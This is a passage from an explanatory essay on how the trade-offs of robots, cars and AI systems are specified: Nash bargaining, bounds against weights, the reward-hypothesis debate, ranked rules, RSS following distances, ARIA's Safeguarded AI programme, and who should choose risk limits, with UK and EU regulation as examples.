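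### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule that avoids both problems. It picks the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains. A party's gain is its improvement over the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail.

Suppose that if the talks fail, the robot will run an old program whose route is as long as C and crosses as much fire as B. The disagreement point is then 8.89 blocks and 1.12 fire zones, the worse value for each party. If the robot takes B on a share p of its missions and C on the rest, the gains are:

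`paramedics' gain = 8.89 − (6.66p + 8.89(1 − p)) = 2.23p`

`fire service's gain = 1.12 − 1.12p = 1.12(1 − p)`

`product = 2.50 × p × (1 − p)`

The product is largest when p is one half, so the robot should toss a fair coin before each mission. It then averages about 7.8 blocks and 0.56 fire zones, and each party gets half of its maximum possible gain. A designer could enter the result in PRISM as a bound of 0.56 on expected fire zones, and minimising distance under that bound would give the same mixture.

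Counting seconds instead of fire zones multiplies the fire service's gain by four for every value of p, so the product is still largest when p is one half. Neither party can end up with nothing, because a gain of zero for either one makes the product zero.

Nash proved that, for two parties, only this rule meets four conditions: no available outcome is better for both parties than the chosen one, parties in identical positions get identical gains, the units used to measure each party's gains don't affect the choice, and removing an option that wasn't chosen doesn't change the choice.

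On a larger map, a program can find the bargaining solution without listing the routes. Like the linear program, it solves for the expected number of times the robot takes each action in each state. It maximises the sum of the logarithms of the gains, which is equivalent to maximising their product. The problem is no longer linear, but standard software can solve it because any local maximum is also the global maximum.

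If the parties forbid coin tosses, B and C both have a product of zero. The invented fourth route from the rescue map, which weighted sums miss, then wins. It has 8 blocks and 0.5 fire zones, which gives a product of 0.89 × 0.62 = 0.55.

### What happens if the talks fail

The fair coin depends heavily on the old program that runs after a failure to agree. Other disagreement points give different answers:

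| If the talks fail | Share of missions on route B |
|---|---|
| The robot travels 8.89 blocks and meets 1.12 fire zones | 50% |
| The robot travels 8.89 blocks and meets 0.56 fire zones | 25% |
| The robot takes route B | 100% |
| The robot stays parked | 0% |

In the third row, the paramedics already have what they want, so they reject any change. In the last row, a parked robot encounters no fire, so the fire service accepts only route C. Whoever decides what happens if the talks fail can therefore largely decide the outcome, and each party has a reason to improve its own fallback before the talks begin.

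Dalrymple's sample specification also uses the parked robot as the comparison that defines harm. If a committee made it the disagreement point too, a party that cared only about risk would have a veto. That may be right for a new machine that endangers bystanders, but it seems less reasonable when the machine would replace something more dangerous, because doing nothing would leave people exposed to the older risk.

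### Whose gains count, and how much

Because the units make no difference, the Nash solution also does not depend on how much is at stake for each party. If fire only scorched the robot's paint while every block of delay led to deaths, the solution would still be a fair coin toss. Taking the stakes into account requires someone to compare the parties' gains, for instance by deciding how many blocks of delay are as bad as one fire zone. The parties were bargaining because they could not agree on that number. If someone did set it, the route with the largest total gain would be C for a number above about two and B for a number below.

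The number of parties also affects the choice of route. Suppose the fire service has three stations and each counts as a separate party. The average weight on distance falls to a quarter, and averaging now picks C every time. The Nash product becomes proportional to p × (1 − p)³, which is largest at p = 1/4, so the robot takes B on a quarter of its missions. Splitting into three has therefore raised the share of missions on the fire service's preferred route, C, from a half to three quarters. People who aren't counted as parties have no effect on the product, and in a rescue those might include the casualties.

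Voting doesn't remove these difficulties. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) warns that simple ways of combining preferences can produce cycles or contradictions. Suppose three people vote on a delivery robot's routes. One ranks the safest route first, then the shortest, then the one with the most packages. Another ranks them shortest, most packages, safest. The third ranks them most packages, safest, shortest. By two votes to one, the group prefers safest to shortest, shortest to most packages, and most packages to safest, so whichever route it picks, a majority would prefer another.

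Specifications are particularly at risk of contradictions because they contain many connected statements. Suppose a care home's three-member committee agrees that the robot must avoid the main corridor if two conditions hold: the corridor is crowded, and bumps there cause serious injuries. One member believes both conditions hold, another believes only the first does, and the third believes only the second does. If they vote on each statement separately, majorities will accept both conditions but reject avoiding the corridor, so the resulting specification will contradict itself.

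*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) adapts voting rules to people who share one MDP but have different reward functions. People can't list infinitely many policies in order, so the method ranks each policy by the share of the policy space that a person likes less. If the only policies are mixtures of B and C, the paramedics rank a policy that takes B on 60% of missions above 60% of the alternatives, and the fire service ranks it above 40%. One of the adapted rules is approval voting, in which each party might approve the best 60% of policies by its own ranking. Both would then approve every mixture that takes B on between 40% and 60% of missions.

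This avoids comparing blocks with fire zones, but like the Nash solution, it ignores how much a party would suffer. The ranks also depend on which policies the model contains, so adding many terrible ones would make every compromise look better.

### The change of focus

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single organisation to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed. It cancelled that part in 2025 because, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple dated 28 November, general AI models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected. Many of the necessary abilities would therefore probably arrive without the programme's help. Dalrymple proposed a broader set of mathematical tools instead, and suggested a formally verified firewall as their first demonstration.

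The agency then dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the original plan had relied on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, which events had ruled out. Teams from the first round could finish their work, including one that had interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains.

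Dalrymple also became a technical adviser, handing leadership of the programme to Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), published on 30 April, describes the handover as recent.

In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by giving AI agents the means to produce software and other systems with proofs that these systems work correctly. The £18 million went to the tools. By November 2026, ARIA was also funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The programme ends in late 2027.

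The plan still has a social part. Ammann wants ways for people to deliberate over acceptable risks, and bargaining rules that work when their preferences are only partly known. These are meant to bring specifications close to "what affected publics would endorse on reflection". The plan also covers how one organisation can trust another's proof without seeing confidential information, and how institutions can keep such systems accountable.

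Its future funding is less clear. In the 2024 call, ARIA promised another £1 million for studying the programme's effects on society and expected to invite proposals around late 2026. In May, Ammann described the tools half of the programme, which includes technical area 1.4, as fully funded. In November, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page listed only the cybersecurity call as open.

Cybersecurity is also a poor test of bargaining rules. Almost everyone who relies on a firewall wants it to keep intruders out, so they have little to bargain over. Someone still has to decide which attacks the proof should cover, though. Electricity would be a much better test, because reducing the risk of blackouts can raise everybody's bills. The programme could therefore end with good methods for combining people's wishes, but without the people affected ever having used them to set a limit.

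### Whether the world model is good enough

The main doubt about the original design is whether anyone can model the world well enough for a certificate to mean much. Suppose a certificate limits the risk of a serious accident to one in a million per year, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important and the true risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, almost all of it from the possible omission. Tightening the certified limit to one in a billion would still leave the overall risk at about 10 in a million.

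Dalrymple's plan addresses this in several ways. Human experts audit the model, and the guarantee has to cover the worst case wherever a probability is unknown. While the system runs, a monitor compares incoming data with the model. If the safety proof for the main controller fails, a backup controller takes over. It performs less well, but its guarantees hold in a wider range of situations. Dalrymple also wanted to start with systems that scientists already understand in principle and can predict, such as electricity grids.

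If the monitor caught nine out of ten omissions in time, the overall risk in the example would fall from 11 in a million to about two. But it can catch an omission only if the sensors pick up some sign of it before the harm occurs. A robot whose map lacks a staircase might notice the edge with a downward-facing camera, but not with a sensor that only measures the distance to walls. The backup controller also has to be safe in a situation that nobody modelled. That is fairly easy for a delivery robot, which can usually stop, and much harder for a power grid or an aircraft.

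Ammann accepts that as AI makes proofs easier, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. The revised plan suggests that for subjects such as climate and epidemics, it may be necessary to check models for consistency rather than correctness.

Software is easier to model, because a proof can describe the same code that the machine runs. Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. This is good evidence for verified software, but it doesn't show that anyone can model a helicopter's surroundings equally well. ARIA's cybersecurity teams will face similar attacks from a separate team of testers, who can look for weaknesses in the proofs' assumptions.

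## Bounds, weights and ranked rules compared

The seven cases state their trade-offs in a few forms, but the guarantees vary widely, even between cases that use the same form.

| Case | What the designers limit or weigh | Form | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-and-rescue robot | Distance and fire zones | Bound on an average | The average is within the limit if the model is right |
| Robot study with 100 participants | Distance, risk and packages | Range of weights, converted into bounds | Every policy left open is within the bounds if the model is right |
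| Simulated robots | Unsafe steps per episode | Mostly a bound on an average | Usually none; training steers the average towards the limit |
| Language models | Learned cost of answers | Bound on an average | Usually none; HC-RLHF limits the chance of returning a model that exceeds the bound |
| Aircraft (ACAS X) | Near collisions and alerts | Weights, adjusted until the system did at least as well as TCAS | Lowest expected cost in the model; the comparison with TCAS rests on simulations |
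| Self-driving cars in research | Progress, time and collisions | Weights | None on the crash rate |
| Safeguarded AI, original design | Probability of harm | Bound with a proof | The probability is within the limit if the world model is right |

### When a bound and a weight agree

If a controller may choose at random between policies, the Pareto front is convex, so every bound has a matching weight. On the rescue map, a limit of 1.12 fire zones selects route B, and so does any weight between 1 and 1.99 blocks per fire zone.

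The match is less useful along a flat stretch of the front. Limits of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 fire zones all have the same matching weight, 1.99 blocks per fire zone, at which routes B and C and all their mixtures tie. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) warns against using such a weight in ordinary MDP software. The software can always return a policy with no random choices, so it might pick route B, with 1.12 fire zones, even when the limit is 0.5.

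Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy has the same expected result, but only random play is safe if the opponent adapts. Similarly, among the policies that tie under a given weight, the designer needs the one that also meets the limit, and the weight alone does not identify it.

Banning randomised policies makes bounds and weights differ further. Some bounds then have no matching weight, as with the invented fourth route on the rescue map. The ban also makes computation harder. Value iteration quickly finds the best non-random policy for a given weight, but Szepesvári proves that checking whether any non-random policy meets a set of bounds is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large problem. The proof turns a map of one-way streets into an MDP with two limits that a policy can meet only by making a round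 trip through every junction, and finding such a trip is known to be hard.

### When the surroundings change

A bound and a weight that select the same policy now can select different ones later. Suppose the care home's robot takes the service passage on every trip. Either a weight that counts each bump as 40 minutes or a bound of at most 0.02 bumps per trip would produce this behaviour.

| Situation | A bump counts as 40 minutes | At most 0.02 bumps per trip |
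|---|---|---|
| Original | Passage: 10 minutes, 0.02 bumps | Passage: 10 minutes, 0.02 bumps |
| A broken lift makes the passage take 16 minutes | Corridor: 4 minutes, 0.2 bumps | Passage: 16 minutes, 0.02 bumps |
| Laundry trolleys raise the passage's bumps to 0.04 | Passage: 10 minutes, 0.04 bumps | No route meets the limit |

A broken lift makes the residents ten times as likely to be hit if the robot uses the weight. If it uses the bound instead, a few trolleys leave it with no permitted route, even though the passage is still much safer than the other route.

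Which result is better depends on where the 40 came from. If the staff consider a bump as bad as a 40-minute delay, the robot is right to use the corridor while the lift is broken. But if engineers found the weight by trial and error, as they did for ACAS X, they have checked it only under the conditions they tested and have to test it again when conditions change.

Choosing between a weight and a bound is like choosing between taxing pollution and capping it. Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that when costs are uncertain, a cap tends to do better if the damage from each extra unit rises steeply, and a tax tends to do better if it stays roughly constant. By that reasoning, a weight suits scuffed paintwork, where each extra scuff does about the same damage, while a bound suits a radiation dose that destroys an organ above some level.

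A bound also links unrelated situations. In an example from Szepesvári, a machine starts each run on the left or on the right. On the left, it can stay put and earn nothing, or move right, which gains 1 point of the main reward but loses 1 point of a second reward. Starting on the right earns 1 point of each. The second reward must average at least zero.

If 60% of runs start on the left, the best policy moves right in two thirds of them. If 80% do, it moves right in only a quarter, because there are fewer runs on the right to offset the losses. The machine's behavior depends on how often other runs start elsewhere, even though its choice and the consequences are the same. With a weight, where other runs started would make no difference. The machine would always move if the second reward counted for less than the first, and never move if it counted for more.

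### The dispute over a single score

Some researchers think that a single score is enough for any goal. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one number, the reward. *Reward is enough* (2021), which Sutton wrote with Silver, Singh and others, goes further and suggests that maximising reward could account for intelligence. An agent rewarded for each round pebble it collected might, for example, have to learn to navigate, use tools and persuade people to help. The paper accepts that objectives can conflict but holds that one reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". It treats problems with several objectives as special cases that a general solution will cover.

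In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that the single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They are right mathematically. They also argue that a learner which receives only the total has no information to guide it when priorities change, whereas one that tracks each objective separately can switch to another policy almost at once.

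Vamplew and colleagues base their argument about safety on the pebble collector, which they find strikingly similar to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make paperclips. They think separate objectives for safety and ethics would make such an outcome less likely. But these objectives help only with harms that somebody has listed, so a machine that maximises pebbles subject to a limit on injuries could still strip every beach. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would not guarantee control of a superhuman system.

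The argument about accountability seems stronger. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking a household robot why it smashed a vase. A robot with one score could report only that swerving would have lowered the score by 3.451. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of running into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then object that the robot overestimated the risk to the dog, or that such a small risk would have been worth taking. These faults have different remedies, and the owner could not identify either from the single score.

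A single score can also mix outcomes with hints about how to achieve them. Knox and colleagues found such hints in 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed. One paper's reward penalised lane changes, which could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

Biology provides evidence for both sides. Vamplew and colleagues point out that animals have separate drives for hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, and that no single signal in the brain plausibly combines them. But evolution produced those drives by selecting only for reproduction. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an artificial agent might likewise develop several objectives from one reward, but consider it more practical to build the objectives in.

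Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that most existing methods that keep objectives separate are efficient only for a small number of them, and that most studies use two to four. One standard psychological theory of human values would require ten objectives.

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, object to using a single score for language models because a weighted sum lets a very helpful answer make up for a serious safety violation. They call for strict priorities or constraints instead. They wrote 91 prompts involving conflicting goals, disagreement between legitimate groups or missing information. In one, a security expert requests code that analyses vulnerabilities. Four models handled the difficulty properly, for instance by asking whether the user had authorisation, in only 13.7% of their 364 responses.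 This suggests a weakness in the models, but it doesn't show that a single score caused it, because the test included no comparison with models trained under constraints.

### What one reward cannot express

Mathematicians have tried to settle part of the dispute by proving which tasks a single reward can describe. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers the usual kind of reward, which depends only on the current state and what happens there. In one example, a machine alternates between two states, with the same two actions available in each, and must take a different action in each state. Two policies do this. A reward that makes both policies optimal must make the two actions equally good in each state. Taking the same action in both states is then just as good, so no reward of this kind picks out exactly the two acceptable policies. For a similar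 reason, no such reward can capture the instruction "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

Abel and colleagues also give a fast method that finds a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise reports that none exists. They ran it on random tasks in small environments, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no suitable reward.

Bounds can handle the two-state example. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives the machine a point each time it takes the second action, with each point worth 10% less than one earned a step earlier. Always taking the second action earns 10 points in total, and never taking it earns none. Requiring between 2 and 8 points leaves exactly the two acceptable policies. Miura proves that a set of bounds can separate any acceptable non-random policies from any unacceptable ones, provided that each acceptable policy differs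 from each unacceptable one in how often it takes some action in some state. The proof does not extend to random policies. A machine that tosses a coin at every step earns 5 points on average, so it meets both limits even though it often repeats the same action. Any other bounds that allow both acceptable policies would also allow the coin-tosser, because its averages are exactly halfway between theirs.

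Giving the robot a memory also solves the problem, because if the state includes the direction of the first move, a single reward can favor repeating it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) mentions later work that resolves the two-state example this way. The failure therefore comes as much from what the state contains as from having only one reward.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that when a designer ranks every policy by several objectives, a single reward can reproduce that ranking only if the ranking rule is a weighted sum of the objectives. Apart from trivial cases, a single reward cannot reproduce the rules "be as fast as possible within this risk limit", "put safety first and use speed to break ties" or "judge each policy by its worst objective".

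With a bound, any delay is justified if it is needed to bring harm down to the limit, but no delay is justified to reduce harm further. A weighted sum has to use the same trade-off between harm and delay whether harm is above or below the limit.

The proof concerns the ranking of all policies, including bad ones. Skalse and Abate show that some reward always works if the only aim is to make one particular non-random policy the best. They prefer the stricter test because learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect ones correctly. Their reason is a good one for the simulated robots, many of which ended training well short of the front. It applies less to the rescue map, where a program finds the best policy exactly.

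Skalse and Abate also discuss instructions about what a machine could do, such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". In any one known environment, a designer can list the states with no way back and penalise them, but no single reward works in every environment. An ordinary bound has the same weakness because its costs are also attached to particular states.

None of this shows that a bound is the better instruction. Bowling and colleagues work out the exact conditions that preferences must meet for a single reward to represent them, and bounds violate two of these conditions. One is independence, a standard condition of rational choice. It requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefers A to B when each has the same probability of being replaced by a third option, C.

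The care-home robot breaks this condition under a limit of 0.11 bumps. If it must use the same route on every trip, it has to take the passage, because the corridor exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss sends the robot through the passage on half of its trips, and the designer chooses the route only for the other half. The preference then reverses, although the routes themselves have not changed. The corridor is now better for those trips because it saves time and the overall average is exactly 0.11.

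A defender of single rewards can fairly call this inconsistent, because a bump bad enough to rule out the corridor on one trip should be bad enough on the next. The best reply is that a bound often doesn't express anyone's complete preferences. It may be a budget, a law or a compromise between people who can't agree on how many minutes a bump is worth.

The theorems therefore show that bounds and weights are different instructions, and that replacing one with the other can change how a learner behaves. They do not determine which one a designer should use. They also have little bearing on Silver and colleagues' main claim that maximising reward could produce intelligence.

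### Ranked rules

A designer who wants neither an exchange rate nor a numerical limit can rank the objectives. Andrea Censi and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy proposed this in 2019 under the name "rulebooks". Each rule assigns every possible drive a score for how badly the drive breaks it, with zero for full compliance. Some rules have priority over others. One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, there is a higher-priority rule that it breaks less badly. If avoiding collisions ranks above comfort, no gain in comfort can make up for a worse collision.

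The ranking of rules can be partial, so designers may leave two rules unranked until a regulator or court decides between them. Adding that decision later does not change the priorities already in the rulebook.

Strict priority causes trouble when the stakes are uneven. Suppose a parked lorry blocks the lane and the car can pass it only by crossing the centre line. If staying in lane ranks above making progress, the car waits until the lorry leaves, even if that takes all day. If progress ranks higher, the car passes the lorry, but it will also cross the line to save one second. A weight can easily express "cross the line to save ten minutes but not to save one second", which neither order of the two rules can.

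At the top of the ranking, the same problem can stop the car altogether. If the highest rule is to minimise the probability of a collision, staying parked nearly always satisfies it better than driving. Even if the controller compared only routes, it would choose one with an estimated risk of 1.00 in a million over one with 1.01 in a million, even if the first took an hour longer, although the difference is probably smaller than the error in the estimate. The lower rules would almost never affect the choice, because two estimates are almost never exactly equal.

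Rulebooks avoid some of this because many drives tie with a violation score of zero on the same rule. If the rule is to pass pedestrians with at least a metre to spare, a car gets no extra credit for leaving two metres, so the next rule decides. Another remedy is to find the lowest achievable risk and accept any policy within a small margin of it. Both remedies put a bound inside the ranking, and someone has to choose its value.

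In a small enough model, a ranking and a large weight select the same policy. The care-home robot always takes the passage if bumps have strict priority, and also if a bump counts for more than 33⅓ minutes. But if the passage became slower, a robot with a weight would eventually switch to the corridor, while one with a ranking would keep using the passage even if it took a week. The infinite penalty for a second reversal in ACAS X is a strict priority. It seems sensible because pilots who get a third contradictory order may stop following any of them.

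### Distance rules for cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) does without averages and rankings. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed it in 2017. It defines a safe distance for each situation and a proper response, such as braking, for when the distance becomes too short. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum gap is:

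`gap = v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)² / (2 × b) − u² / (2 × c)`

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u is the speed of the car in front. The rear car takes up to t seconds to respond, and in the worst case its acceleration during that time is a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than c. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

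If the gap is at least this long and the assumptions hold, the rear car cannot hit the front one. This applies throughout every trip and requires no estimate of how likely the front car is to brake.

But the required gap depends heavily on the assumptions. The table uses invented but plausible values for two cars travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), with a response time of 1 second and an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The last column shows how many cars, each five metres long, could pass along one lane in an hour if all kept the minimum gap.

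| Hardest braking by the front car (m/s²) | Weakest braking by the rear car (m/s²) | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 103 metres | 1,000 |
| 6 | 4 | 84 metres | 1,210 |
| 8 | 6 | 60 metres | 1,660 |
| 8 | 8 | 39 metres | 2,470 |

In all four rows, the rear car is guaranteed not to hit the front car if the assumptions hold. With the last row's limits, the road can carry about two and a half times as many cars as with the first's, but the guarantee fails on a wet road where the rear car can brake at only 4 m/s². Even the first row does not cover a front car that hits a fallen tree and stops dead, which would require a gap of 159 metres.

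The 2022 standard IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions that developers of a safety model must make about other road users in a set of common driving situations, such as how hard the car in front might brake, but it does not set the values. A developer who picks 8 metres per second squared because very few drivers brake harder accepts the risk from those few. Picking 6 instead shortens the gap by 19 metres but increases the risk.

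## Who should choose the trade-off

In the seven cases, whoever built the system usually chose its trade-off too.

| Case | Who chose | When | Who bears the risk | Could outsiders see the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-and-rescue robot | Researchers | Before the computation | Nobody; it is an example | Yes |
| Robot study with 100 participants | Participants, whose answers the researchers turned into limits | Before the computation | Nobody | Participants saw the resulting plans |
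| Simulated robots | Researchers | Before training | Nobody | Yes, a limit of 25 |
| Language models (Safe RLHF) | Researchers | Before each round of training | Anyone the answers affect | Only in an appendix, on a scale that means little to outsiders |
| Aircraft (ACAS X) | Engineers and other experts | Between rounds of simulation | Passengers, crews and people on the ground | The results, but not the costs |
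| Cars on the road (Tesla) | The company, then the driver | Before release, then on each trip | Everyone on the road | The profiles, but no expected crash rate |
| Safeguarded AI, original design | The people affected | After seeing proofs and sample runs | The people affected | Yes, in the plan, but nobody has used it yet |

The clearest numerical safety limits come from cases where nobody could get hurt. A researcher risks little by publishing a limit of 25 unsafe steps, but a carmaker that published an expected number of injuries might face lawsuits. The people with the most control over a dangerous system may therefore have the least reason to state its trade-off openly.

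### Designers and standards committees

Designers know which trade-offs are possible and how each number affects the machine's behavior. For example, it took engineers to find penalties that stopped ACAS X from repeatedly reversing its advice.

British safety regulation relies on this kind of knowledge. The regulator sets goals, and the company chooses how to meet them. The company must then present a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to the nuclear industry in 1965, after a fire at the Windscale site.

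An engineer can show that a risk ratio is 1.48%, but deciding whether that is acceptably low requires a value judgement, which is easily mistaken for a technical one. For example, whether an alert is a "nuisance" depends partly on how bad an interrupted landing is compared with a small chance of a collision.

Habli and colleagues want the safety case to explain each trade-off so that the people affected, or their representatives, can understand and accept it. That would make the judgement visible. But they count regulators as representatives, so a company might meet the requirement without consulting anyone at risk. They also acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work. Safety cases can turn into a paperwork exercise, a danger highlighted by the review into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006.

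Standards committees can draw on more people than one company's engineers. One member of the aircraft committee wanted to involve the pilots' union, which would help, although the union does not represent passengers.

### Users

People want different things, and users can often tell quickly when a setting doesn't suit them. A machine that already has several policies can then switch immediately.

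The user may not have to adjust the trade-off themselves. *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) proposes a machine that starts with a default policy and watches the user's face and voice. If the user seems displeased, the machine moves along the Pareto front to a policy that should suit them better. Harland and colleagues argue that nobody can know a new user's preferences with certainty, so some correction has to come after the machine has done something unwanted. That is acceptable when a cleaning robot interrupts a meal, but it's a poor way to set a limit on collisions, which are too rare and too serious for the machine to learn the limit from users' reactions to them.

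Users can also impose risk on others, like the hypothetical driver whose faster profile exposed other people to 6 cents of crash risk per trip. An economist might reply that the driver should pay 6 cents per trip, which would make the faster profile no longer worthwhile.

The charge corrects the driver's incentive if someone can estimate the harm. But a driver whose time is worth more than the charge would pay it and carry on, and a cyclist would face the same danger. Anyone who thinks the cyclist has a right not to face that danger will want a limit instead of a charge.

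### People exposed to the risk

Cyclists bear part of the risk and get none of the saved time, so they have a stronger claim to be heard than drivers. People exposed to the risk may also notice problems that designers have missed. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports that the self-driving vehicles on trial in the city are not wheelchair accessible. The committee also heard no convincing plan for protecting a passenger who has a medical emergency or is assaulted. These concerns are about which objectives to include, so adjusting the weights on speed and collisions would not address them.

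The choice of trade-off can depend on who is consulted. The British Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Many of the drivers considered most people careful and competent behind the wheel, but many of the non-drivers disagreed and said they felt unsafe on the road.

Giving each of a city's millions of road users a veto would be impractical, because nobody could then introduce a machine that raised anyone's risk, even one that made almost everybody safer. Separate limits for each group are a more workable way to protect people. Suppose crashes in a city kill 80 people in cars and 20 cyclists a year, and self-driving cars change these figures to 45 and 30. A limit on total deaths would allow the change, since the total falls by a quarter, but a limit on cyclists' deaths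 would block it, because they rise by half.

Vamplew and colleagues describe a gentler alternative, a formula that sorts people's outcomes from worst to best and gives the worst ones the most weight. Averaging can let the majority's interests override a minority's, a common fault that this formula avoids. Someone still has to decide whose outcomes count and how much extra weight the worst-off should get.

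### Regulators and legislatures

Governments have the authority to set limits for everyone, and voters can remove a government whose choices they reject. Participants in the British workshops thought that government should set the safety standard for self-driving vehicles, and they were wary of letting developers set their own standards or assess themselves. But governments often act slowly and fail to specify a numerical limit, as two recent laws show.

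Article 9 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires that the risk remaining in a high-risk system "is judged to be acceptable". According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, high-risk uses include safety components of critical infrastructure and AI in robot-assisted surgery. Article 9 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, because they have their own EU safety laws. The article does not specify who judges the risk. In practice, the company that provides the system judges first, and an outside assessor or public authority may check its work later. The company must also test the system against probability thresholds defined beforehand, so it has to write numbers down, but it chooses them and need not publish them.

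A defender of the Act can reply that no single number could cover both surgical robots and exam-marking software, which are both high-risk under the Act. Technical standards are meant to fill in the detail, but they are late, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites that delay as one reason for amending the Act. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those inside products.

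The Commission had wanted to link the delay to whether the standards were ready, but according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final text sets fixed dates instead. If the standards are still missing by those dates, each company will have to judge what is acceptable without them. Raposo, who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU has only given itself more time.

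### How Britain avoided choosing a number

In Britain, successive bodies left it to others to decide how safe a self-driving vehicle must be. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, consulted on three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. Opinions were divided, so the commissions recommended that a minister set the standard. Parliament then passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, whose aims are safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers" and safer roads overall.

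The transport secretary therefore had to choose between "equivalent" and "higher". The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published on 17 June, proposes "equivalent". The department argues that this is already stricter than matching the average driver, who may be tired, distracted or drunk. It expects a higher standard to delay the introduction of vehicles that could save lives.

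This argument depends on how long a higher standard would delay self-driving cars and how much safer it would make them, as an invented example shows. Suppose the trips that these cars would replace now kill 1,000 people a year. Cars that meet the lower standard would save 200 lives a year, starting now. Cars that meet the higher one would save 400 a year, but would arrive three years later. After six years, each policy would have saved 1,200 lives, and from then on the higher standard would have saved more in total, unless the first cars improve in the meantime. The consultation estimates neither the delay nor the extra safety.

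The department also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It argues that early trials will be too small to test one and that crash records are unreliable in some areas. Early trials will clearly be too small to test a target for deaths. Roughly one person dies for every 200 million vehicle miles in Britain. A fleet as dangerous as today's drivers would have about a 5% chance of covering 600 million miles without a death, so a company's cars would need to drive about that far without a death to show convincingly that they were safer. The American study of Waymo's cars that the department cites covered 56.7 million miles. Less serious crashes are much more common, so a target for them would take far less driving to test.

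The department proposes to judge behaviour instead, such as how well a vehicle anticipates hazards. Behavioural standards can still be quite exact. The Dutch vehicle authority, for example, defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. But the minister also has to report every year on whether the vehicles are achieving the Act's aims, which seems hard to do without comparing crash rates. Lack of data is a good reason not to demand statistical proof before the first cars are allowed on the road, but a weaker reason to leave crash rates out of later reviews.

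So no one has fixed the number in advance. The minister's decisions about individual vehicles will imply one, and the annual reports may eventually reveal it. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) reports that the final principles will go to Parliament for approval in 2027.

### Citizens' panels

A panel of ordinary people can include some whom companies and ministers rarely meet, and it can give its members time to learn. At the British workshops, participants watched a video, questioned experts and discussed road incidents before giving their views.

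The results also partly support the sceptics. Participants generally knew little about real collision rates. They often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the incidents they were shown, which comes close to demanding no crashes at all. They broadly accepted the standard once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's, but they could not know how much higher without a number.

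The organisers should fix some of this. If they give a panel worked-out options to compare, such as saving 200 lives a year starting now or 400 a year starting in three years, the panel does not need to know crash rates beforehand. People can have sensible views on that choice without being able to calculate the figures.

A panel's mandate is harder to establish because nobody elected it. The department followed the participants in describing good driving as behaviour, but it rejected the numerical standard that one of them suggested and published its reasons. When a panel only advises, the government can follow just the advice it likes, but letting the panel decide would leave voters no way to remove the people making the decision. It seems best for a panel to recommend a limit and for an elected body to adopt it or explain publicly why not.

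### Whether mathematics can settle what is safe

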